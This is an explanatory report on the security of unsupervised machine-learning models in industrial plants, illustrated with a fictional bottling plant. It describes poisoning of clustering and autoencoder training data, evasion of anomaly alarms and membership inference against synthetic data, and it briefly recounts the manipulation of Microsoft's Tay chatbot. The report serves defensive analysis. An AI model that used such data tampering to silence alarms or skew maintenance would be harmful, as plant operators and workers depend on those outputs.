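# Security risks of unsupervised learning in industrial operations

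## Unsupervised learning in an industrial plant

Unsupervised learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a model to unlabeled data, meaning data with no record of the right answer. A supervised model of a pump would learn from past vibration readings that an engineer had marked as healthy or failing, while an unsupervised model learns from the readings alone. This is a practical advantage for industrial firms because sensors produce readings every few seconds for years, faults are rare, and marking them in the archive takes up engineers' time. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023), a review of 86 papers, makes the general point that more data can be used when labels aren't needed.

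Plants use unsupervised models to cluster records by similarity, detect anomalies and generate synthetic data. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data differ too much. A synthetic data generator learns the distribution of real records and produces artificial ones, which a firm may be more willing to share than its own measurements.

All of this happens in or next to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. A model's output can cause a valve to close or a worn bearing to stay in place for another year.

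### From sensor to business network

A fictional bottling plant mixes a soft drink in tanks and pumps it to filling machines. A sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the value to a controller, a small rugged computer. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and commands an actuator, here the inlet valve, to open or close. Control loops like this run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to the guide to OT security that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2023.

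A supervisory system sits above the controllers. It collects readings from the whole line, displays them on a screen and lets operators change set points. A database called the historian stores the readings. Sensors, actuators, controllers and supervisory computers make up the industrial control system (ICS). NIST notes that many modern plants also connect the ICS to the corporate network so that managers can see production. Plant data reach planners, analysts and outside firms through this connection.

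Engineers commonly describe the route with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels from 0 (field devices) to 5 (the enterprise). Firms often place a buffer network, called a "demilitarized zone", between levels so that office computers cannot connect directly to controllers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, uses the levels to show where AI is or may be used in critical infrastructure. The table below condenses that scheme and adds the bottling plant.

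| Purdue level | What it contains | AI uses in the joint guidance | Bottling plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations | Vibration, level and flow sensors |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a safe state | Valve and pump controllers, no model |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators | Autoencoder on tank readings |
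| 3 | Site-wide supervision, historian | Predictive maintenance from historian data, support for operators' decisions | Clustering of pumps by vibration |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow optimization, analysis of OT data together with office data | Generator of synthetic sensor records |

CISA mostly discusses "predictive ML models" and does not single out unsupervised ones, so the last column is inferred from the data each model needs. Even so, the models fit CISA's description closely. Pump clustering needs months of history, which the historian stores. The tank model needs live readings and a screen to display its alarms, so it belongs with the supervisory system. The generator runs on exported data, close to the people who deal with suppliers.

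### How the models learn

Clustering depends on a measure of distance between records. In k-means, the engineer first picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its records, and repeats until no record changes group. Suppose five pumps vibrate at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 4.0 and 4.4 millimetres per second, k is 2, and the centres start at 1.0 and 1.2. In the first round, only the pump at 1.0 joins the lower centre, so the upper centre moves to 2.75, the mean of the other four. The pumps at 1.2 and 1.4 are now nearer to the lower centre and switch groups. The final groups are three pumps with a mean of 1.2 and two with a mean of 4.2. The algorithm always stops, but poorly chosen starting centres can produce a poor grouping.

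Single-linkage clustering does not need k. Every record begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters as the gap between their nearest members. The engineer chooses the distance at which merging stops. With a limit of 1.0, the five pumps again form a quiet group and a rough group, because the gap from 1.4 to 4.0 is 2.6. Adding two pumps at 2.3 and 3.2 leaves no gap larger than 0.9, so all seven merge into one cluster, although the quietest and the roughest are as different as before. k-means with k set to 2 would still have split them, so the result depends on a choice of algorithm that a maintenance planner may never hear about.

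An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. An encoder squeezes the readings through a narrow middle layer, and a decoder tries to restore them from what is left. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) gives a typical training objective, in which *S* is the number of training readings, *d* the number of values in each, *x* a reading and *x̂* its rebuilt version:

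$$J = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\frac{\lVert x_j-\hat{x}_j\rVert^2}{d}$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to make *J* small. The middle layer is too narrow for the network to copy its input, so it has to use regularities in the training data, such as faster outflow from a fuller tank. The network tends to reconstruct readings poorly when they break those regularities, so the error can serve as an anomaly score. However, an autoencoder may also reconstruct some abnormal readings well.

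A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records. The discriminator receives a mix of real and artificial records and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator so that its records score as more likely to be real. If training goes well, the discriminator ends up doing little better than guessing. The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for its artificial records, without access to real ones. Those scores reflect the real data because the discriminator has trained on real records. Mohus and Li also describe the variational autoencoder, which generates artificial records by feeding random noise into the decoder half of a specially constrained autoencoder.

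### One alarm decision

The bottling plant's tank model takes two inputs, liquid level and outlet flow, each scaled so that 0 is the bottom of the sensor's range and 1 is the top. At one moment the scaled reading is (0.60, 0.40) and the autoencoder's reconstruction is (0.55, 0.42), so the level is off by 0.05 and the flow by 0.02. The plant scores each reading by its largest error and sets the alarm threshold at 0.10. The score here is 0.05, so there is no alarm. If the outlet valve had jammed half shut, the reading might have been (0.60, 0.15) and the reconstruction (0.56, 0.36). The largest error would then be 0.21, and the operator would get an alarm.

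Other scoring rules are just as defensible. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024), which applies autoencoders to data from the Curiosity rover on Mars, adds up the absolute errors. This would give the first tank reading a score of 0.07, compared with 0.00145 under the formula above, which averages the squared errors. A threshold is therefore meaningful only with the scoring rule it was set for.

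The threshold usually comes from the training data. The rover work sets it at the 99.9th percentile of the training errors, so about one training reading in a thousand would have set off an alarm. For a tank that reports once a minute, the same rule would produce between one and two false alarms a day even if nothing in the plant changed. Operators can deal with only a limited number of false alarms, which is their alarm budget. One way to stay within it is to raise an alarm only when the error stays above the threshold for a set time, but then a brief spike goes unnoticed, whatever caused it. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) uses this method with a network that predicts the next readings.

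### From output to action

The planner at the bottling plant services pumps in the quiet cluster once a year and pumps in the rough cluster every three months. A pump that moves from rough to quiet therefore loses three of its four yearly inspections, and any consequences appear months later. In a hypothetical business case for predictive maintenance on an industrial generator, CISA sets the goal of detecting failures 30 days ahead and names one risk, premature replacement of equipment. For the pumps, replacing one too late probably costs more than replacing it too early, because a worn pump in the quiet cluster runs until it stops the line.

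The tank model's output takes effect faster. When an alarm appears on the operator's screen, the operator slows the filling line and a technician goes to look at the tank. If no alarm appears, the operator takes that as a reason to carry on. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) describes a more elaborate version, which compares the total error with a threshold, ranks the individual sensors by how much each contributes, and uses a lookup table to find the subsystem at fault. Its output determines which part of the machinery a technician opens up.

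The synthetic records affect the plant through another company. The bottling plant sends them to the supplier that maintains its filling machines, so that the supplier does not see the real production data. The supplier uses them to choose the warning limits in the machines' software, and the plant installs the update. If the generator has underrepresented hot summer weeks, for example, the limits will be wrong for those weeks, and the plant's engineers will see what looks like a fault in the supplier's software, with no obvious link to the plant's own model.

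### Wrong outputs without labels

With labels, an engineer can set some data aside, compare the model's answers with the known ones and compute an error rate. None of the bottling plant's models can be tested this way. k-means with k set to 2 returns two groups whether or not the pumps fall into two groups, and the plant has no label showing that pump 14 is rough. When the tank model raises no alarm, the tank may be fine or the model may have missed a fault. A synthetic record doesn't correspond to any particular event, so analysts can only compare the whole synthetic set with the real data, and only in the respects they think to check.

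Published results can make unsupervised learning look easier to evaluate than it is in a working plant. The 2019 work on lightweight networks reports precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of attacks that the alarms catch) for two water-system datasets, SWaT and WADI, using labels that come with the data. A working plant has no such labels. It has only late and incomplete evidence, such as a technician's inspection, a failed bearing or a spoiled batch. Even that evidence is hard to interpret, because a pump from the quiet cluster that breaks down may have been in the wrong cluster or may just have been unlucky.

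The assumption that the training data were normal is equally hard to check. *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020) says that in network monitoring the baseline "is assumed to be normal at the time that it is captured". If one of the tank's valves was already sticking during the month the training data came from, the autoencoder learned to rebuild the sticking as well.

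### Drift and retraining

Drift is a change over time in the data a process produces, which makes a model trained on the plant's earlier normal behavior less accurate. *DAICS (2020)*, a detector for industrial control systems, gives two everyday causes in water treatment, a larger tank and a replacement valve that works differently. Wear, new recipes and the seasons cause drift more slowly. CISA lists lost productivity and reduced safety and availability among the effects of drift.

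Suppose the bottling plant replaces its tank with a bigger one. The level now rises more slowly for the same flow, but the autoencoder rebuilds the readings as though the old tank were still there, so the errors climb above 0.10 even on normal days. The engineers usually have to respond, because operators soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off all day. They can retrain the model on recent readings or keep it and move the threshold. DAICS tunes its threshold automatically, and the lightweight-network detector updates its threshold statistics with incoming data, a practice its developers call common in online anomaly detection. CISA likewise tells operators to keep refining models with new OT data.

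Retraining without labels makes the plant's recent behavior the new normal, including any faults. Suppose a filter clogs so slowly that the scaled outlet flow falls by 0.01 a month. If the plant retrains the model every month, the flow changes by only 0.01 between retrainings, which is too little to trigger an alarm. After a year the flow is 0.12 below its original value, enough to have triggered an alarm if the model had not been retrained. This happens without any tampering, but poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data, uses the same mechanism.

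### Operational use and security use

The bottling plant uses all of its models operationally, to help run or improve the plant. Firms also buy anomaly detectors as security products, to reveal intruders. The two uses differ in their purpose and in who answers the alarm, and much less in their mathematics. The autoencoder in the 2020 work on false data injection uses a reconstruction error and a percentile threshold to look for measurements that an attacker has forged, much as the rover model looks for unusual driving.

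NIST's laboratory tests show how far security monitoring and fault detection overlap. McCarthy and colleagues tried four commercial products on a robotic workcell and a simulated chemical process. Their aim was cybersecurity, but they note that the tools can also reveal malfunctioning equipment. One product monitored data in the historian, and its test cases included a failed door sensor, an inspection station that rejected every part and an overheating workcell, as well as abnormal process values sent to a controller. They write that a deviation in historian data would typically count as "an operational anomaly". In their mapping to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, monitoring historian data does not fulfil any of the framework's detection functions by itself, though it supplies data that security monitoring needs. The product worked with preset limits, so the tests are better evidence of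 the usefulness of process data for both purposes than of how learned models perform.

The tank model could serve both operational and security purposes without any change to its weights. A jammed outlet valve produces inconsistent level and flow readings, and so does an intruder who forges the level reading but leaves the flow alone. In both cases the error rises above 0.10 and triggers the same alarm. If the alarm goes only to the maintenance team, the model is in operational use, and a technician will look for a mechanical fault. If it also goes to the security team, the model is a security detector as well, and somebody has to ask whether the reading is genuine. The two teams are unlikely to want the same threshold. Maintenance would prefer a higher one to avoid needless trips to the tank, while security would prefer a lower one because a small mismatch may be the only trace an intruder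 leaves.

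## Why the security of these models is neglected

Mohus and Li end their review with the hope that its focus on vulnerabilities could motivate firms to consider security and "not just use unsupervised models for their utility". They collected research papers and have no data on firms, so their review can't show whether firms look only at utility today, as this wording implies. The review is good evidence of what researchers have studied, but finding out what companies do requires interviews and surveys.

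Mohus and Li searched four databases, most recently in August 2022, followed citations in both directions and narrowed 9,129 candidate papers to 86. Of these, 42 cover GANs, 25 autoencoders and 10 clustering, with a few papers counted in more than one category. Mohus and Li also compared four earlier surveys of machine learning security and found that none covered attacks on autoencoders.

For the bottling plant, this order of attention is almost the reverse of what it should be. The generator of synthetic records runs furthest from the machinery but belongs to the family with the most papers. Clustering has the fewest papers of the three, although the pump clusters determine how often a technician inspects a pump. Researchers have also studied different dangers in each family. Attackers target privacy in 79% of the GAN papers, while six of the ten clustering papers study poisoning. In 2022,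 an engineer worried about a poisoned autoencoder would have found only a handful of papers, though the balance may have shifted since.

### What practitioners report

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the earliest of the practitioner studies, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations about attacks on machine learning systems and the defences against them. At each organization they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. All 28 called the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

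Siva Kumar and colleagues place 22 of the 28 organizations in their sample in security-sensitive fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity. If even those organizations had done so little to secure their models by 2020, a factory's maintenance department had probably done no more.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected 139 completed questionnaires from practitioners. Before naming any particular attack, they asked participants about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. In the free-text answers, attacks specific to machine learning came up 21 times, ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times, and worries about data, often vague ones, 52 times. Awareness across industry is probably lower than these counts suggest. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities,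 one of them devoted to a toolkit for testing models against attack, and nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined because they knew too little about the subject or saw no relevance in it.

Neither study explains very well why people who call security important do so little about it. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, set out to answer that question with 21 interviews, averaging 80 minutes each, with data scientists and data engineers. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning. All but one had put no defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks. Mink and colleagues group the causes into three barriers:

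- Practitioners have little reason to learn about the attacks and little usable material to learn from. Project requirements, compliance courses and degrees drive what they study, and these almost never include the subject. The compliance courses dealt with passwords and phishing.
- Practitioners cannot judge the risk to their own models. They test for accuracy and odd inputs, and some hold wrong ideas about what an attacker needs. One participant, whose company let clients query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.
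- Companies are organized in ways that push the work aside. Nobody clearly has responsibility for it, the teams that would have to cooperate rarely talk, and deadlines, budgets and accuracy targets come first.

Mink and colleagues recruited their participants on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and warn against generalizing from them. The interviews are better evidence that these barriers exist than of how common they are.

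Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and compared their backgrounds with their concern about attacks. Those with a background in security were more concerned, while a background in machine learning had no significant link with concern. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, was 0.035 for education in security and 0.056 for education in machine learning. With only 12 participants, the difference between these values means very little. Grosse and colleagues support the same idea more firmly, because participants in their larger sample who already knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of their participants at a conference in 2023, so some of their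 evidence may be older than the publication date suggests.

### How far this applies to plants

All four studies cover machine learning in general, so the claim that industrial plants neglect the security of their unsupervised models is partly an inference. The table shows how little of the evidence comes from people who work with unsupervised models or in plants.

| Study | Participants | Nearest link to plants or unsupervised learning |
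|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organizations | One food processor, no energy or water company |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | 14.4% used unsupervised learning |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | Three worked on car parts, maintenance images, and oil and gas reserves |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals | One had worked with clustering |

In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, the participant whose work was closest to a factory floor detected faulty car parts and also made financial forecasts. He thought the main security issue was preventing data leaks and knew of no security issues specific to models. His team tested its models hard, and he promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke one. Mink and colleagues note that such tests look for accidental errors and would be unlikely to reveal a weakness to a more sophisticated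 attack. Another participant, who classified oil and gas reserves, said that he was usually not involved in gathering the data, so he would have had difficulty knowing whether someone had tampered with it.

It seems reasonable to extend these findings to industrial plants, but a good survey of manufacturers or water utilities would be stronger evidence. Plants might do better than the firms in these studies because process engineers already distrust their instruments, and many plants separate control networks from office networks, which makes the data harder to reach. Official advice has also appeared since the studies, including CISA's 2025 guidance. However, plants may not follow that advice, and separate networks don't protect a model trained on data that has already left the control network.

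### Testing the explanations

Missing labels can explain why a plant would be slow to notice an attack, but they do not explain very well why nobody prepared for one. A firm that tracks a supervised model's accuracy may notice when it falls, and Mink and colleagues point out that such monitoring could indirectly reveal some attacks, including poisoning. The pump clusters have no accuracy to track. However, Mink and colleagues recruited people who worked on predictive models, and 56.8% of the participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues used supervised learning. Many of these people had accuracy figures, and security was still a low priority.

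Some monitoring is possible without labels. One of Mink's interviewees occasionally used statistical tests to compare current data with data from a month earlier. At the bottling plant, this would catch a sudden shift in the tank readings. It would probably miss the slowly clogging filter, or an attacker who changed the readings just as slowly.

Unclear ownership is a more likely reason for the neglect. The security team's reviews usually don't include the operations staff who run a plant's models, and interviewees described a similar separation in other businesses. A manager at a bank told Mink and colleagues that his team and the information security team had never worked on a project together. When asked who should defend the models, several participants named the security department, the IT department or the web developers. At the bottling plant, the maintenance planner owns the pump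 clusters and the security team looks after servers and networks, but neither is responsible for asking whether a vibration reading could be false.

Handing the models over to the plant's security team would not necessarily solve the problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from four leading security conferences that apply machine learning to security problems such as detecting malware. In more than half, the threat model (the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change) was at least partly inappropriate because it left out attacks on the learning itself. Security specialists wrote these papers, and they expected people to attack the systems they were building. A plant's security staff would need time, training and formal responsibility for protecting the models.

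Many plants also buy their models inside other products. A vibration monitoring package may cluster its readings without the buyer knowing that it contains a model. None of the four practitioner studies measures how common this is, but they show that some people who knowingly use outside technology assume it is secure. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations, of which ten used machine learning as an online service and only two built their systems from scratch. One respondent expected the service provider to supply robust algorithms, and many security analysts assumed that popular free libraries had already been tested against attack. A plant engineer would probably assume the same about a sealed monitoring unit under warranty. The assumption is risky even if the maker is careful, because the maker does not control the readings that the plant puts into the unit.

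There is less research on defences than on attacks. Mohus and Li found a lack of general defences for unsupervised models, with one large exception, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can affect what a model reveals. It appears in 27 of the GAN papers, though it somewhat reduces the quality of the generated data. It protects the confidentiality of records and was not designed to keep an alarm working when someone feeds it false readings. Some defences from supervised learning do not work against poisoning in generative models, including one that removes neurons that contribute nothing on clean data and another that looks for odd patterns of activity inside the network. Several of the clustering papers describe an attack but offer no defence. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021) describes a similar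 gap in research on computer-controlled physical systems. It reports that k-means is used extensively there, but that few researchers had considered what a system should do once it is under attack.

According to the interviews, few engineers look for a defence, so few run into this gap. None of the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues knew of any ready-made tool, although three years earlier Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed several toolkits for testing models. Participants found research papers hard to follow and harder to apply. More research would help mainly if someone built it into software that practitioners already use, which several participants asked for.

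### Attacks on record

The last explanation is that firms have heard of few attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 participants whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. When asked for a short description, most of the 24 did not clearly describe an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches that may have had nothing to do with machine learning, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave replies that were blank or too vague to classify.

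Five replies, 3.6% of the sample, concerned attacks on machine learning. Three were about evasion, which means altering the data given to a finished model so that it gives the wrong answer. In one of these, job seekers had tailored their applications to suit a recruitment system. The other two involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two replies were about poisoning. One participant reported only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other reported that employees of a partner firm who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

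Mink and colleagues list better-known cases. Attackers poisoned the malware detection system of VirusTotal, a service that scans files, so that it flagged harmless files as malicious. Others got past the facial recognition of the Chinese financial company Ant Group and impersonated its customers. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse. Kakkad and colleagues describe how the bot retrained itself on the messages people sent it and how its replies became aggressive within 24 hours.

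None of these descriptions mentions an industrial plant or an unsupervised model that helps to run one. None of the studies set out to cover plants, so they provide little evidence of how often such attacks occur. The record is also likely to be incomplete, since a firm that does not monitor its models for attacks has nothing to report. At the bottling plant, a technician who finds a worn bearing replaces it, and nobody checks whether the vibration record was genuine. Low numbers may therefore understate the problem, but the gaps in the record are not evidence of a large hidden total.

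Of the possible explanations for the neglect, the shortage of incidents has the most direct support in the survey. Grosse and colleagues counted the safeguards each organization had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents. The number depended on whether the organization had experienced a circumvention, how likely participants thought an attack was, and how far along the organization was in using AI. The organization's size made no significant difference. This suggests that firms act after they have been harmed, although a survey taken at one moment can't confirm it, because firms with more safeguards may also be better at noticing attacks.

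Publicity also seems to matter. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organizations which attack would hurt them most, poisoning received the most votes, with ten. The researchers suggest this may be due to the fame of the chatbot Tay, which one financial technology company mentioned by name. Industrial users of clustering have no equally famous incident to learn from.

The shortage of known incidents and the lack of a clear owner account for most of the neglect these studies describe. Missing labels and sealed products probably add to it in plants, but there is less evidence for this.

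### When neglect is a mistake

A firm can have good reasons to leave something unprotected. The argument that it should not do so with an unsupervised model has four premises:

1. The model's output changes what the plant does.
2. Someone hostile can alter the data that the model learns from or receives.
3. Altering the data gains that person something they could not get more easily in another way.
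4. Safeguards cost less than the loss they prevent.

If all four hold for a model, the firm is making a mistake by ignoring its security, but if any one fails, the firm may be right to spend its money elsewhere. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each model, and the bottling plant could reach a different answer for each of its three.

The first premise holds for the pump clusters because the planner uses them to schedule inspections. It would be weaker if the planner checked each pump's history before changing its schedule. People often drop such checks once a model has worked well for a while, so the planner's habits matter more than the written procedure.

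Practitioners most often deny the second premise. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. In eight replies, participants doubted that anyone would be motivated to attack, and in five they said that a person checks the data. Some of them may well be right about their own systems. But several people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed treated data as safe because it was internal or came from a client, without knowing whether anyone had protected it on the way. In a plant, the data may pass through sensors, the historian and a contractor's laptop before it reaches the model, and one weak point among them is enough to make the premise true.

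This premise needs a small change for the synthetic records. If they reveal too much about the real production data, the supplier that receives them can do harm by reading them, without altering anything.

### The objection that attackers have simpler routes

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Someone who wants to stop a bottling line can send a phishing email, encrypt the supervisory computers and demand a ransom. Working out how to mislead an autoencoder seems like an academic exercise by comparison. The analyst who called attacks on machine learning futuristic meant roughly this, and one participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues likewise wrote that traditional attacks still seemed the most prevalent.

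Researchers on network intrusion detection have made the same objection in more technical terms. Many published attacks use gradients, which are calculated inside a model and show which small change to the input will shift the output most. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers cannot access a deployed detector's gradients and that outsiders cannot normally query the system. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who noted that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) uses the phrase "Real attackers don't compute gradients" to sum up a broader position by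 Apruzzese and colleagues.

Much of this also applies to a plant. The tank's level and outlet flow depend on each other just as network features do, and an outsider can't normally send test readings to the tank model and see whether they raise an alarm. A firm that has read only about gradient attacks could reasonably rank them among its lowest security priorities.

Attackers can also mislead a model without using gradients. The same 2026 paper calls simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical form of attack. Attackers can also use trial and error, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests for malware detection, but they need some way to see the results, which a plant may not reveal. The Twitter users who spoiled Tay needed no inside knowledge because the bot learned from whatever they sent. A tank model that retrains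 every month on its own recent readings has a somewhat similar weakness, although far fewer people can send it data.

The objection also treats the simple route and the attack on the model as alternatives, but one can lead to the other. An intruder who gets in through a phishing email may be able to reach the historian but not command a valve, and could then affect the process only by falsifying data. An intruder who does control the valve can cause a spill without attacking the tank model, but may want to attack it as well to keep the alarm silent for as long as possible. The value of that attack depends on how much the extra time is worth.

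For people who already have access, tampering with the data may be the simplest attack. The employees who sabotaged labels in the survey by Grosse and colleagues did not break into anything. Unsupervised models have no labels to sabotage, but people still supply and select their data. Suppose the bottling plant pays an outside contractor for each pump inspection, and the same contractor takes the vibration readings. The contractor inspects each pump in the rough cluster four times a year and each pump in the quiet cluster only once, so it earns more if the readings are high. Billing for visits that never took place would be easier, but it would leave false invoices, while an inflated reading would look like a sign of wear.

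The objection is weakest for synthetic data. A supplier curious about the plant's real output could try to break into its network, which is difficult and illegal. Or it could study the synthetic records on its own computers, where the plant would never see it. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues raised a similar worry about membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The participant worried that the company's clients could use this attack to learn things about their competitors that they would not normally find out.

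Even a firm that accepts these replies might say that phishing and ransomware should come first in its budget. For most plants that is probably right, and some of the same spending protects the models too, since an intruder who can't get into the historian can't alter the training data there. But protection against intruders does little about a client, contractor or supplier with legitimate access. Mink and colleagues interviewed a manager who believed that the security team's general protections would be enough for his models, even though clients could send the models inputs and see the results.

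The third premise therefore holds fairly well for the synthetic records and, if a contractor has something to gain, for the pump clusters. For the tank model, it depends on an intruder who already has deep access. Whether the firm should act then depends on the fourth premise, and safeguards that take little effort make that decision easier. For instance, if a technician's last inspection does not match the pump's cluster, someone can take a second reading before the planner changes the schedule. This takes a few minutes and would also catch a loose sensor, so the plant would benefit even if no attacker ever targeted its pumps.

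## What an attacker wants, knows and can change

Two of the four premises, that someone hostile can alter the data and that they benefit from doing so, depend on who the attacker is. The contractor who inspects the bottling plant's pumps takes the vibration readings and so could alter them, while a stranger on the internet normally could not. A threat model states what a particular attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that the pump clusters are secure has no definite meaning, because any machine learning model fails against someone who can rewrite all of its data.

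### The parts of a threat model

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) takes a scheme for describing attackers in supervised learning and adapts it to clustering. It classifies an attacker's goal by the kind of damage (to integrity, availability or privacy) and by whether the attack is targeted at particular records or indiscriminate, meaning it may affect any of them. A contractor who wants extra visits to pump 14 has a targeted goal, while a saboteur who wants the planner to stop using the clusters has an indiscriminate one.

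An attacker's knowledge can cover the data, the features the system computes from each record, the algorithm, and its settings, including any starting values. An attacker may know only some of this, or may have a substitute for what is missing. Biggio and colleagues consider it more realistic that an attacker lacks the actual data but can collect similar data from the same source. A contractor who services the same make of pump at other factories would be in that position.

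Capability is what the attacker can do to the data. In their framework the attacker can add up to a fixed number of records, and limits on the values keep those records plausible. If a vibration sensor measures from 0 to 10 millimetres per second, a record of 40 would give itself away. The three parts fit into one expression:

$$\max_{A'\in\Omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\left[g(A';\theta)\right]$$

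Here *A′* is the set of records the attacker supplies, and Ω represents the attacker's capability as the collection of all sets they can supply. The symbol θ stands for the facts about the system, and μ for how likely the attacker thinks each version of those facts is. The function *g* scores how well the records serve the attacker's goal. An attacker with full knowledge has no uncertainty to average over, so only the score for the true system remains.

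An attacker may be unable to carry out an attack that works in theory. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) point out in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* that the attacker still has to build real samples with the calculated feature values, which may not be easy. In a plant, the difficulty depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can edit stored numbers can enter any value, but someone at the pump is limited to what a sensor can physically pick up.

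### Harm to a model without labels

With labels, an attack on a classifier shows up as additional errors. The pump clusters have no correct answers to compare with, so Biggio and colleagues measure harm as the change from the clustering that the same algorithm produces on untouched data. One of their measures is:

$$d(Y,Y')=\lVert YY^{\top}-Y'Y'^{\top}\rVert_F$$

*Y* is a table with a row for each record, a column for each cluster, and a 1 where the record belongs to the cluster. *Y′* is the same table after the attack. The product of *Y* with its transpose has a 1 for every pair of records that share a cluster, so the difference between this product and the one for *Y′* marks the pairs that the attack joined or separated. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It equals the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, because each pair appears twice. The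 calculation excludes the records that the attacker added.

Single-linkage clustering puts the five pumps at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 4.0 and 4.4 into a group of three and a group of two, so four of the ten possible pairs share a group. If an attacker had invented two pumps to supply the readings at 2.3 and 3.2, all ten pairs would share a group, and the planner could no longer tell quiet pumps from rough ones. Six pairs would have changed, and *d* would be √12, or about 3.5. This is an availability violation, which Biggio and colleagues define as worsening the clustering as much as possible.

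An integrity violation changes the grouping of chosen records and leaves the rest mostly alone. In a plant with 100 quiet and 100 rough pumps, moving one rough pump into the quiet group changes whether two pumps are grouped together for 199 of the 19,900 pairs, or 1%. Merging the two groups changes about half of the pairs. The share of pairs changed therefore measures how widely the clustering changed, and it may be low even when the damage is serious, such as when the one pump that moved is about to fail.

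The same comparison with untouched data works for the plant's other models, though Biggio and colleagues define it only for clustering.

| Model | Integrity violation | Availability violation | Privacy violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump clusters | One worn pump moves to the quiet group | Quiet and rough pumps merge | An outsider infers from the groups how hard each line runs |
| Tank autoencoder | A jammed valve no longer raises an alarm | Constant false alarms make operators switch it off | An outsider learns the plant's usual flows from the model |
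| Synthetic data generator | Records for hot weeks come out wrong | The records become useless to the supplier | The supplier works out real production records |

Comparing the output with and without an attack can mislead, because the untouched output may be wrong. An attack that accidentally improved a bad clustering would still count as a violation. A GAN trained twice on identical data can also produce two different generators, so a tester has to train several times on clean data to learn how much the results vary without any attack. Unlike a tester who adds the false records and knows which ones they are, a working plant usually has only one version of its data and does not know whether anyone has changed it.

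### The NIST taxonomy

NIST maintains a broader classification of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) is the latest edition. NIST's web page for the taxonomy shows no later one, and its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list the 2025 edition.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by goal, knowledge and capability, and adds the stage of learning at which they happen. It lists many more capabilities than the clustering framework does. An attacker may control the training data, the data given to a finished model, the model's parameters or its source code, or may be able to query the model and see its answers. The sixth item on the list, a limit on the attacker's control over labels, does not apply to a model without labels.

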